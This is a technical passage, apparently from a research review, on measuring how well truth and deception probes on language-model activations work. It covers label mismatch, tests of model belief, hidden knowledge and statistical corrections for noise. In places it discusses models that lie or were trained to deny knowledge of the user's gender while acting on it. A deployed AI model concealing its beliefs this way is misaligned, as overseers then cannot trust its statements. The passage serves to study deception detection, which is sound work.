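Medical researchers rely on the same kind of independence when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) applied a standard correction to a cell test for precancerous changes in patients with HIV. The reference was a biopsy that detects 74% of cases and correctly clears 91% of patients without them. The correction raised the test's sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.89 and its specificity from 0.89 to 0.96,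 raising balanced accuracy from 0.77 to about 0.92. In simulations, the correction recovered the right values when the two tests' errors were independent but failed when the errors were correlated, and the failure may not be visible in the corrected figures.

The correction can fail badly for a probe that ignores beliefs and responds only to a surface cue, such as sentence length, that happens to differ between the true and false statements in a dataset. Suppose the probe's AUROC against the world labels is 0.77, half of the statements are true, and p and q are again 0.8 and 0.2. The correction would raise the score to 0.95, when it should lower it to 0.66, the probe's actual AUROC against beliefs. That AUROC is lower because the probe tracks beliefs only as far as beliefs track the facts.

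Surface cues of this kind are common. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* notes that a model's correct and incorrect answers tend to differ in length and phrasing. To keep the probe from relying on such cues, the researchers appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to tell whether the appended word was right. They balanced the four combinations of correct or incorrect answer and "True" or "False", so that neither the answer nor the appended word alone could predict the target.

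This lowered AUROC for two of the three models on new questions from the trivia collection used for training, in one case from 0.75 to 0.69. It beat conventional training in five of six comparisons on two other collections, which suggests that conventional probes used cues specific to the training set. The two methods also read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

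The balancing does not rule out surface cues completely. If length predicts correctness, a probe could still learn that "True" is usually right after a short answer and usually wrong after a long one. Non-linear probes, which did best, can learn such combinations. The target also still depends on whether the answer is factually correct, so the method does not address wrong answers that the model believes.

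A subtler cue is how natural a statement sounds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. If a dataset's false statements are made by swapping in random names, the model may assign them lower probability even when it has no belief about the fact. A probe that tracks likelihood would then score the true statements higher within each belief group, and the corrected AUROC would be too high.

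### What mismatched labels do to training

Researchers usually train probes on world labels too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn that a probe may then learn the researchers' labelling instead of the model's knowledge. Whether this happens depends on which labels disagree with the model's beliefs.

If the mismatches are random, so that p and q are the same whatever else the activations contain, every probe's observed AUROC is the same increasing function of its AUROC against beliefs. The probe with the highest observed AUROC therefore also has the highest AUROC against beliefs.

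A difference-of-means probe needs more training statements when some labels disagree with the model's beliefs. Suppose the model believes a fraction p of world-true statements and a fraction q of world-false ones, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations of believed and disbelieved statements. The average over world-true statements is pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀, and the average over world-false statements is qm₁ + (1 − q)m₀. Their difference is (p − q)(m₁ − m₀), which points in the right direction but is shorter. The sampling error stays about the same size, so the probe needs roughly 1/(p − q)² times as many statements to find the direction equally well. At p − q = 0.6, that is 2.8 times as many.

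Other fitting methods have weaker guarantees. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) discusses an artificial dataset on which any rate of random label flips reduces logistic regression and similar linear methods to guessing. It also shows that strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes most such methods robust to these flips. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) traces the problem to the quantity that fitting minimises. In logistic regression, corrupted labels add terms to this quantity that do not cancel and can shift the best fit.

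Random label flips can also hurt linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse covariance matrix, but they affect its AUROC less than its error rate. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, simulated two classes, one nine times as common as the other, and flipped 30% of the training labels. The method's error rate stayed above the best possible rate of 7.0% however much data they added. When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, though, random flips leave the method's direction unchanged and only misplace its cut-off, which doesn't affect AUROC.

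Label mismatches do more harm when they are concentrated on obscure facts than when they are spread evenly. Suppose the activations imply a 95% chance that the model believes an obscure statement and an 80% chance that it believes a famous one. If 40% of world labels disagree with the model's beliefs on obscure statements and none do on famous ones, the chance of a "true" label is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59 for the obscure statement and 0.80 for the famous one. A probe that predicts world labels as well as possible will therefore rank the famous statement higher, even though the model is more likely to believe the obscure one.

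Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that label errors leave the best ranking unchanged if they become more common as the correct label becomes less certain, and if the difference between the two classes' error rates meets a further condition. This pattern may describe a model's guesses, but it does not fit confident false beliefs, such as the belief that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Errors that fit the pattern can still make practical methods less accurate. When Menon and colleagues added such errors to a set of handwritten digits, a standard linear method classified 98.5% of clean test images correctly with 12% of the training labels flipped, but only 74% with 38% flipped.

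Label errors concentrated in one kind of statement can also change the direction a probe learns. As an extreme example, suppose that the model encodes belief along one direction for famous facts and along a perpendicular one for obscure facts, with equal strength and equal spread in every direction. Half of the training statements are famous, with p − q = 0.9, and half are obscure, with p − q = 0.2. A difference-of-means probe would weight the two directions equally if trained on belief labels, but 0.9 to 0.2 if trained on world labels. If the belief-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.95 against beliefs on obscure facts, the world-trained probe would have 0.69, and grading it against world labels would lower that to 0.54. Correcting the grading alone would raise the score only to 0.69. The probe's direction would not change if the model encoded both kinds of fact along the same direction.

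There is some evidence that models represent obscure facts along other directions. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* reduced one model's activations to the 32 directions that captured most of the variation in the training set. A probe trained on these kept 82% of its lead over chance on ordinary trivia but only 26% on PopQA, a collection with many obscure subjects. PopQA's labels are also flawed, because models often responded to its ambiguous questions by asking for clarification, which the automatic grading marked as wrong.

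It is uncertain how far such errors move probes in practice. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) relabelled statements about invented things as true and retrained sAwMIL probes on 21 models. The probes stopped accepting a median of less than 2% of true statements for cities, 4% for drugs and 8% for definitions, far less than the 40.6% for definitions in the group's experiment on 16 models. The 21-model experiment kept a second set of invented names in the "not true" class, which may have held the boundary in place.

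## How can a study find out what a model believes?

To correct for mismatched labels, a study has to estimate p and q, the shares of true and false statements that the model believes, from the model's other behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a definition that suits this purpose, in which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. On this view, a model's answer is evidence that it has a belief, and the evidence is stronger if the model would have been less likely to give that answer without the belief.

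### One correct answer

The simplest test is to ask the model a question without any pressure to lie, and count the fact as believed if the answer is right. Cooney and colleagues used this test for their prompted lies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) define a similar test called neutral elicitation. If a prompt pushes a model to deny a claim, they make the smallest change that removes the pressure, and count the claim as believed if the model is then very likely to state it.

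A model that guesses at random among four options passes a single-answer test a quarter of the time. Suppose a model knows 90% of famous facts and 20% of obscure ones, and guesses the rest. It passes on 92.5% of the famous facts, and only about 3% of those passes are guesses. It passes on 40% of the obscure facts, but half of those passes are guesses. The test is therefore least reliable on obscure facts, where a study most needs it.

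If every error comes from guessing, the study can estimate the share of facts the model knows. With 40% accuracy on four options, that share is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20%. Correcting an AUROC requires only the shares, not a label for each fact. However, a model that knew 40% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest would also score 40%, and one answer per question can't distinguish the two cases.

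Errors in the answer key can also spoil the test. Cooney and colleagues checked an existing dataset on hazardous science, in which a response is labelled a lie if the model answers correctly in several harmless wordings but wrongly once the user announces a harmful purpose. They used a model without refusal training to check the official answers, and it disagreed with them for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model made mistakes too, but spot checks by hand suggested a similarly high error rate in the underlying questions.

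Open questions make lucky guesses rarer, but they are harder to mark. In a pilot for *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, the number of facts that counted as known in English rose from 6 to 30 out of 200 once the researchers accepted alternative names for the answers. In the full study, a separate check still found a marking error of 4.6% to 13.4%, mostly from right answers marked wrong. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* describes requests for clarification, which pose a similar problem because a model that asks which person the user means may well know the answer.

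### Repeated answers and grades of knowledge

Asking a model the same question several times makes lucky guesses easier to spot. Von Klinski and colleagues sample five answers at temperature 1 to check what the plain assistant says consistently, which they call the model's "default belief". Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output. At 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token.

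If the test requires all five answers to be right, a model that guesses afresh among four options each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing (about 0.1%). The study by von Klinski and colleagues uses only yes/no questions, which raises the chance to 1 in 32 (about 3.1%).

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* sorts facts into three grades instead of using a single cutoff. The researchers drew eight answers at temperature 0.7 for each of 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in both Arabic and English, from five models. They graded a fact as known if at least 75% of the valid answers were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. With eight valid answers, a fact needs at least six correct answers to be graded known and at least two to be graded weak.

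The table compares the chances of passing each test, assuming that the answers are independent of one another.

| Requirement | Model guesses between two options | Model guesses among four options | Model gives the right answer 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| Five correct out of five | 3.1% | 0.1% | 59% |
| At least six correct out of eight | 14.5% | 0.4% | 96% |

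Requiring five correct answers out of five excludes nearly all guesses, but it also excludes many facts that the model knows and occasionally gets wrong. Requiring six out of eight keeps almost all of those facts, but on yes/no questions it also accepts one guess in seven. The "weak" grade works only for open questions, because on a four-option exam a model that knew nothing would get it 63% of the time.

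Some grades are also more repeatable than others. When the researchers drew fresh answers from one model for 5,004 facts, 98.9% of the "unknown" grades stayed the same, as did 93.3% of the "known" grades but only 59.6% of the "weak" ones. Grades near a cut-off will inevitably change sometimes. If a model gives the right answer 70% of the time, a test of eight answers will grade the fact "known" 55% of the time and "weak" in nearly all other cases. One answer was often enough to identify an unknown fact, since 91% to 97% of the facts that failed a single-answer test were also unknown on the full test. That percentage is high partly because unknown facts were common in the collection.

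Asking a question repeatedly doesn't help much when a model guesses the same way every time. Suppose a model knows nothing about a set of towns, but on each question gives one country 90% of the probability because that country is populous. If that country is the right answer for a quarter of the towns, the model answers correctly all five times on about 15% of the questions, instead of the 0.1% expected from guessing uniformly among four options. Shuffling the options would remove the effect of a preference for the third option, but not of a preference for populous countries.

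The grades also don't separate false beliefs from the absence of a belief, and this difference matters for p and q. They count only correct answers, so a model that names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace eight times out of eight gets the same "unknown" grade as one that names eight different wrong cities. To label beliefs, a study should therefore record which answer the model repeats, whether or not it is right. A repeated wrong answer suggests a false belief, although a consistent guess would look the same.

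### A margin on answer probabilities

A study can also read the model's probabilities directly, without drawing any samples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, showed a model some worked examples and then asked whether an email was spam. They compared its logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, for "Yes" and "No":

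margin = highest logit for any spelling of "Yes" − highest logit for any spelling of "No"

Tyagi and Heimersheim kept a spam email if the margin was above zero and a genuine one if it was below zero. The odds of "Yes" against "No" are e raised to the power of the margin, so they would keep a spam email with a margin of 0.1, where the split between the two tokens is only 52% to 48%. They call their threshold permissive and suggest a stricter one for future work. For example, requiring a margin of at least 2.2 in the right direction would mean odds of at least nine to one.

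A stricter margin doesn't remove a general preference for one answer. Suppose a model is asked whether emails are spam, and it adds 1.5 to the logit for "Yes" whatever the question. A spam email that it has no idea how to classify then gets a margin of 1.5 and passes. A genuine email that it correctly judges to be genuine, with an unbiased margin of −1, gets 0.5 and fails. Also asking the opposite question, whether the email is genuine, can correct this. If the preference for "Yes" is the same for both questions, taking half the difference between the two margins cancels it.

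### Tasks that need the belief

A study can also give the model a task that depends on a belief without asking about the belief directly. To test whether a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a researcher could ask where a new ambassador to Australia should look for a house. This kind of test is useful when a model might deny a belief if asked about it outright.

Cooney and colleagues used this approach on models they had trained to treat the user as a woman or as a man while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. One task was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective's form depends on the speaker's gender. On new tasks of this kind, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved as intended 78% of the time, compared with 60% for those based on the earlier Qwen 3.5 27B.

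These percentages have no obvious threshold above which a model counts as holding a belief. Cooney and colleagues note that their tasks make the belief relevant but not necessary, so even a model with a firm belief would not reach 100%. A model can also appear to hold a belief that it lacks. For example, masculine forms are the default in French, so they are weaker evidence of a belief about the user's gender than feminine forms are. Running the same tasks on the untrained model would show how much of the behaviour is a default.

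For obscure facts, the main risk is that the test misses a belief the model holds. The task usually requires further knowledge or reasoning, and if the model gets that part right 80% of the time, the test misses a fifth of the model's beliefs.

### What filtering to known facts buys and costs

Most studies use these tests to decide which facts to discard. Tyagi and Heimersheim do so because a probe for dishonesty should not be graded on whether the model knows the facts. Discarding facts would help a lot in the earlier example, where the model knew 20% of the obscure facts and guessed the rest among four options. If a study kept only the facts that the model got right five times out of five, fewer than 1% of them would be guesses. World labels and belief labels would then almost always agree, and p − q would be close to 1.

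If a study tests a probe only on facts the model knows, the result doesn't apply to poorly known facts. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, one 12-billion-parameter model knew 10.0% of the facts in English and 6.5% in Arabic. If a probe scored 0.95 on those known facts, the score would describe at most a tenth of the collection.

Filtering also makes models harder to compare, because the filter keeps different facts for each one. For pairs of models from different families, the facts both knew made up only 16% to 61% of the facts either knew. A probe could score higher on one model only because its filter left easier statements. Von Klinski and colleagues kept a question only if all three of their models passed, which solves this problem but narrows the range of facts further.

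A narrower range also changes reliability, even if the probe's random error stays the same. Suppose the stable part of a probe's score averages 2 for statements the model knows are true, −2 for those it knows are false, and 0 for those it knows nothing about. The model knows nothing about half of the true statements and half of the false ones. Stable differences between individual statements add a variance of 1 around these averages, and random error adds another 1.

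| Facts included | Reliability within each class | Reliability across both classes |
|---|---|---|
| All facts | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Known facts only | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Within each class, filtering removes the stable difference between known and unknown statements, so random error makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. Across both classes, filtering removes the statements in the middle, which increases the stable variance. A study therefore can't use reliability estimated on famous facts to correct a score on obscure ones. It would be better to keep all the facts and report results separately for each grade of knowledge.

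### Knowledge that behaviour does not show

All these tests rely on the model's output, which may understate what it knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and defined the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher, a measure that resembles an AUROC for a single question.

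They then compared scores from the model's output with scores from a linear probe on its activations. The output scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. The probe showed more knowledge than any of the output scores for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

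One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus with a name like a BMW engine's. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer scored higher in three pairs when scored by the probability of generating it, in five by the probability of "True", and in all eight by the probe.

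In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the correct answer was added to the sampled ones, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in about one in six of these questions, or 9% of all questions. This is unlikely to be luck, because a random ranking would do as well only if each question had about five different wrong answers. With 50, it would succeed only one time in 51, and 1,000 attempts to name an obscure person's spouse would normally produce many more than five names. The probe was also unlikely to have favoured the added answers because they were improbable, since its correct training examples were the model's top choices, while the wrong ones were sampled more randomly.

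*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* argues that there is no large set of facts that models know but won't state. For 91% to 98% of the facts graded unknown, the right answer never appeared in eight samples. This is compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' findings, since an answer that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples is unlikely to appear in eight. The paper also cites its probe for missing knowledge, but that probe detected whether the model was likely to answer correctly, not whether it would favour the right answer if shown it.

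Hidden knowledge would bias the correction for mismatched labels upwards. If output tests give an estimate of 0.6 for p − q when the true value is 0.7, the correction turns an observed AUROC of 0.77 into 0.95 instead of 0.89. Asking the model to judge an answer reduces the problem. In every comparison by Gekhman and colleagues, the probability of "True" revealed more knowledge than the probability of generating the answer. Asking for a judgement also suits truth probes better, because they classify statements supplied to the model.

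Hidden knowledge may not count as belief. Under the definition Smith and colleagues use, information would not be a belief if only a trained probe can extract it and it never affects what the model does. A study that counts such information as belief is effectively using a probe to decide what the model believes.

### Is a test of belief already a lie detector?

To label a statement as a lie, a researcher has to show that the model believes the opposite. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is itself a form of lie detection, which makes the evaluation of lie detectors partly circular. Test sets can only include lies that some method has already exposed, so they may leave out the lies that are hardest to detect.

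Smith and colleagues explain that researchers can often establish what a model believes by questioning it, if its answers stay consistent across rewordings. But a model that is keeping up a lie will also lie under questioning, so researchers have to infer its belief from another context and assume that it carries over. It may not, because a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, and concluded that the prompt had changed its belief about itself. In role-play scenarios from the MASK benchmark, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity.

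Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training their probes mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, such as a web search result. The transcript then shows what the model had good reason to believe. This works well for many lies, but it can't show whether a model remembers an obscure fact, because putting the fact in the conversation would give the model the answer.

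Researchers can also train a fact into the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept this as evidence of belief if the model predicts the training text well and could not have done so without absorbing the fact. Smith and colleagues are more cautious because training on invented documents does not always implant a belief, especially when the claim is implausible, so researchers still have to check the result with the usual tests.

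The circularity is much less serious for a truth probe on ordinary facts than for a deception probe on a model's hidden goals. A model has no apparent reason to lie about which country a small town is in, so wrong answers under a neutral prompt are more likely to come from ignorance, false beliefs or marking errors than from concealment. Repeating questions and checking the answer key can reduce or expose many of these errors.

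The belief test should not share the weaknesses of the probe being tested. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that future studies could filter facts with a second probe, which they expect to be more robust than their margin test. But if both probes respond to how familiar a phrase is, the filter will tend to remove facts where familiarity is misleading, and the probe being tested will score too well on the rest.

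## How do reliability and errors-in-variables corrections work?

A probe's scores can be noisy even when the belief labels are perfect. Corrections for this noise range from Spearman's formula for correlations to errors-in-variables models, which are regressions that allow for error in the predictor as well as the outcome. All of them need extra evidence about the noise, usually from repeated readings. Whether a study can get that evidence for a probe on obscure facts is a separate problem.

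### The classical error model

The classical model splits each reading into two parts:

observed score = stable value + random error

For a probe, the stable value belongs to the fact and is the same in every reading. The error averages zero, has no relation to the stable value and is independent from one reading to the next. The variances of the two parts therefore add up, and reliability is the stable share:

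R = stable variance / (stable variance + error variance)

Two readings of each fact are enough to estimate R. Because their errors are independent, the readings share only the stable value, so their covariance equals the variance of that value. If both readings are equally noisy, their correlation equals R.

What counts as error depends on which readings the researcher treats as repeats. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological tests on language models, Lin (2027) distinguishes test–retest reliability, which comes from giving the same test again, from parallel-forms reliability, which comes from different prompts with the same meaning. Test–retest reliability is not very informative for a probe, because the same text produces essentially the same activations and so the same score. A probe's replicates therefore have to be different wordings. Lin cites studies in which even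 small changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

The stable value is the average score over all wordings the researcher accepts as equivalent, so it includes any bias that appears in every wording, such as a preference for familiar names.

### Spearman's correction and the value of averaging

Suppose a study compares a truth probe's scores with another noisy measure, such as the model's stated confidence. If the two sets of errors are independent, noise leaves the covariance between the measures unchanged but divides the stable variance of each measure by its reliability. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so

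observed correlation = stable correlation × √(R₁R₂)

Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by √(R₁R₂). With an observed correlation of 0.42 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the estimate is 0.42 / √0.48, or 0.61.

World labels that disagree with the model's beliefs need a different correction, the rule based on p − q. A label has only two values, so an error on a "true" item can only turn it into "false". The error therefore depends on the correct label, which violates the classical model's assumption that the two are independent.

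Averaging several readings reduces the noise itself. The average of K equally noisy readings keeps all the stable variance and 1/K of the error variance. Dividing the stable variance by the new total gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = KR / (1 + (K − 1)R)

| Readings averaged | Starting from R = 0.2 | Starting from R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
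| 8 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The researcher has to average the scores for each fact before computing anything else. Computing a separate AUROC for each of four wordings and averaging the four results does not reduce the attenuation, because each AUROC is still based on one reading per fact.

A study that analyses averaged scores must also use the reliability of the average. Suppose the AUROC without noise would be 0.95 and a single reading has a reliability of 0.2. Averaging four readings raises the reliability to 0.5, and the study would observe an AUROC of 0.88 if the scores follow bell curves. Correcting this with the average's reliability gives 0.95, but using the single-reading figure gives 0.995.

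If some wordings are noisier than others, weighting them equally leaves more error in the average than necessary. Wang and Feng (2023), in *A Flexible Method for Diagnostic Accuracy with Biomarker Measurement Error*, show how to combine two laboratory tests for the same substance. The error variance of each test is its total variance minus its covariance with the other test, and the best weights are inversely proportional to these error variances. For two wordings with error variances of 1 and 3, the weights are three quarters and one quarter, and the weighted average has an error variance of 0.75, compared with 1 for the plain average.

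### Why the score's role matters

Noise has different effects depending on whether the probe score is the outcome or the predictor in a regression.

Suppose a researcher regresses the score on whether the model believes the statement, coded 1 or 0. The score is the outcome, and the slope is the class gap, the difference between the two classes' average scores. As with the blood pressure readings, noise in the score doesn't bias this gap, but it makes the estimate less precise and lowers the correlation and the AUROC.

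Now suppose the researcher predicts lying from a deception probe's score. The slope of a linear regression is the covariance of predictor and outcome divided by the variance of the predictor. Noise in the predictor doesn't change the covariance, but it raises the variance from the stable variance to the stable variance divided by R. Therefore

observed slope = R × slope on the stable value

Noise spreads the scores out horizontally without changing the outcomes, which flattens the line.

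The slope shrinks less if the researcher first rescales the scores to a standard deviation of 1, as is common for measures without natural units. Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, point out that rescaling partly hides the noise, because it forces the noisy scores to have the same spread as the stable values would. The slope is then multiplied by √R instead of R. At a reliability of 0.25, a raw slope keeps a quarter of its size and a rescaled slope keeps half, so a researcher who divided the rescaled slope by R would get twice the correct value.

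A regression needs no correction if it is only used to make predictions from future scores that are just as noisy, because the flatter, uncorrected slope gives the right predictions for them. Estimating how lying varies with the stable value requires the steeper, corrected slope.

### Converting reliability to AUROC

For AUROC, the usual correction assumes that the scores of each class follow a bell curve and that both curves have the same standard deviation. Let d be the class gap divided by this standard deviation. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one then follows a bell curve too, with a mean equal to the gap and a standard deviation √2 times that of one class. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

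AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Noise leaves the gap alone and divides the standard deviation within each class by √R, where R is now the reliability within a class. It therefore multiplies d by √R, and

Φ⁻¹(observed AUROC) = √R × Φ⁻¹(AUROC without noise)

For an AUROC of 0.95, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. A within-class reliability of 0.20 reduces this to 1.645 × √0.20, or 0.736, and Φ(0.736) is 0.77. Noise alone could produce the fall from 0.95 to 0.77 only if four fifths of the variance within each class were error.

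| Reliability within each class | AUROC if 0.95 without noise | AUROC if 0.80 without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

To correct an observed AUROC, a researcher applies Φ⁻¹ to it, divides by √R, and applies Φ to the result. Wang and Feng give the example of a laboratory test with an AUROC of 0.75 whose errors have the same variance as the stable values, so R is 0.5. Without error, the test would reach 0.83. They intend the correction to help laboratories decide whether a promising substance deserves a better and more expensive test. For a probe, the corrected AUROC similarly estimates what the probe would achieve if its scores were averaged over a very large number of wordings. A monitor that scores only one wording of each statement still performs at the observed level.

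#### Why pooled reliability gives the wrong answer

Computing reliability across true and false statements together gives a figure that is too high for this formula. The class gap is a stable difference between statements, so it adds to the stable variance, and a large gap can make a noisy probe look reliable.

The example below uses equal numbers of believed and disbelieved statements and, within each class, a stable standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.20. Reliability across both classes is then 0.37.

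| Quantity | Without noise | With noise | Shrinks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class gap | 2.33 | 2.33 | nothing |
| d | 2.33 | 1.04 | √0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.77 | follows from d |
| Correlation between score and class | 0.76 | 0.46 | √0.37 |
| Slope of class on score, linear regression | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Slope of class on score, logistic regression | 2.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Correcting the AUROC of 0.77 with the pooled reliability would give only 0.89. The pooled reliability is still the right one for the correlation and the linear slope, since both use the variance of all the scores together. If the scores in the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, the logistic slope equals the class gap divided by the variance within a class, so measurement error multiplies the slope by the within-class reliability.

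The same problem arises whenever a regression includes other variables. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, simulated blood pressure readings with a fixed amount of noise. As they made blood pressure depend more strongly on age, overall reliability rose from 0.625 to 0.98, but the slope for blood pressure in a regression that also included age stayed at 0.625 times its true value. Likewise, correcting a regression of lying on probe score and statement topic requires the reliability within topics.

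#### Unequal noise, skewed scores and fixed cut-offs

*Correcting AUC for Measurement Error* (Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu, 2015) describes a version of the formula for when the two classes differ in noise. In this version, 1/R is 1 plus the ratio of the summed error variances to the summed stable variances. If both classes have a stable variance of 1 and their error variances are 1 and 3, then 1/R is 1 + 4/2 = 3. The effective reliability is 1/3, slightly below the average of the two classes' reliabilities, 0.375.

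Rosner and colleagues also developed a method for skewed measurements, which first converts them to a scale on which they look normal. They applied it to 1,209 Swiss women, using a urine marker of painkiller use to identify the 128 with signs of poor kidney function. Three urine samples per woman gave a reliability of 0.65 in the women with poor kidney function and 0.50 in the rest. The correction raised AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.62, because the formula enlarges the gap between AUROC and 0.5, which was already small. A measurement with low reliability may therefore still have low accuracy after correction. In simulations with skewed data, the formula that assumes normal measurements left more bias, and its confidence intervals missed the right value too often.

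A researcher should therefore apply the formula to a probe's raw score, w·h + b, rather than to the score after the logistic function maps it to between 0 and 1. The mapping leaves AUROC unchanged, but it bunches scores near 0 and 1 and changes their reliability. Even raw scores may not follow a bell curve if a class mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't.

World-labelled classes have this problem too, because each mixes believed and disbelieved statements. A study that needs both corrections should correct for the label mismatch before the noise. For example, if the observed AUROC is 0.77, p − q is 0.8 and reliability within each belief class is 0.5, the mismatch correction gives 0.84 and the noise correction then raises it to 0.92. The opposite order would give 0.94.

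Removing noise can reduce the share of lies that a probe catches at a fixed cut-off. Wang and Feng give the formulas, which treat each class separately. Suppose a deception probe catches 30% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers, with a reliability of 0.5 in both classes. Most lies score below the cut-off, and noise pushes some of them over it. Without noise, the same cut-off would catch only 23% of lies but flag 0.05% of honest answers. If the classes have equal spread, lowering the cut-off until the probe again flagged 1% of honest answers would catch 59% of lies.

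### Regression calibration

Regression calibration corrects a slope when the noisy score is the predictor. Nab and Groenwold describe the following steps:

1. Fit the regression with the noisy score and note the slope.
2. Estimate the error variance, either from replicates or from earlier studies. With replicates, this is the variance among readings of the same item, averaged over items.
3. Subtract the error variance from the total variance of the score. If the regression includes other variables, use only the variance that they leave unexplained.
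4. Divide the result by that same total to get the attenuation factor, and divide the slope by this factor.

In one example, a 10 mmHg rise in pregnant women's blood pressure was associated with a 1.18 μmol/L rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Four readings taken half an hour apart gave a reliability of 0.6, and regression calibration raised the slope to 2.04. The correction also widened the 95% interval from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23.

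A researcher without replicates can try a range of plausible error variances. When Nab and Groenwold pretended to have only one reading per woman and varied the error variance from 37 to 59, the corrected slope ranged from 1.75 to 2.38. The spread shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumed error variance, but not which value is right.

The method is only approximate for logistic regression, and it works well only when the effect is small or moderate or the noise is low. A good probe can violate both conditions. In the illustration with a within-class reliability of 0.20, dividing the logistic slope of 0.47 by the pooled factor of 0.37 gives 1.26, a little over half the correct value of 2.33.

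### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, makes the noise worse on purpose to find out how the result responds, and then works backwards. It has three steps:

1. Add simulated random errors to the scores. Their variance is usually 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 times the error variance already present.
2. Recompute the result at each noise level, repeat this about 100 times, and average.
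3. Fit a curve to the averages and extend it back to the point where the total error variance would be zero.

Cook and Stefanski developed SIMEX for additive errors. *Measurement errors in control risk regression* explains that it extends to any kind of error a researcher can simulate. SIMEX could therefore correct an AUROC directly, without assuming that the scores are normally distributed. But the researcher still has to know the error variance, and the result depends on the shape of the extrapolation curve.

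The corrected AUROC can depend heavily on which curve is fitted. For example, a probe with a noise-free AUROC of 0.95 and a within-class reliability of 0.20 has an observed AUROC of 0.77. The four levels of extra noise lower it to 0.73, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.68. Extrapolating from these five points to zero noise gives 0.81 with a straight line and 0.86 with a quadratic curve. Both fall well short of 0.95 because AUROC rises more and more steeply as the noise approaches zero. With a reliability of 0.5, the quadratic curve gives 0.94.

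Nab and Groenwold found a similar shortfall for slopes. Across their simulations, which gave the methods correct information about the error variance, the median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19% for SIMEX. SIMEX was biased in linear regressions whenever reliability was below 0.8. As samples grew, its 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value, and with 10,000 observations they contained the right slope only 53% of the time. Regression calibration is the better choice for a linear slope, and SIMEX is more useful for results that have no simple formula.

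### Two noisy readings as instruments

Instrumental variables can correct a slope without a separate estimate of the error variance. The researcher needs two readings of each item whose errors are independent of each other and of the outcome. One reading serves as the predictor and the other as the instrument, a variable that picks out the part of the predictor free of its own noise:

1. Regress reading 1 on reading 2 and keep the predicted values. The errors in reading 1 don't carry over, because reading 2 can't predict them.
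2. Regress the outcome on these predicted values.

In a linear regression with no other predictors, the result is

slope = covariance(outcome, reading 2) / covariance(reading 1, reading 2)

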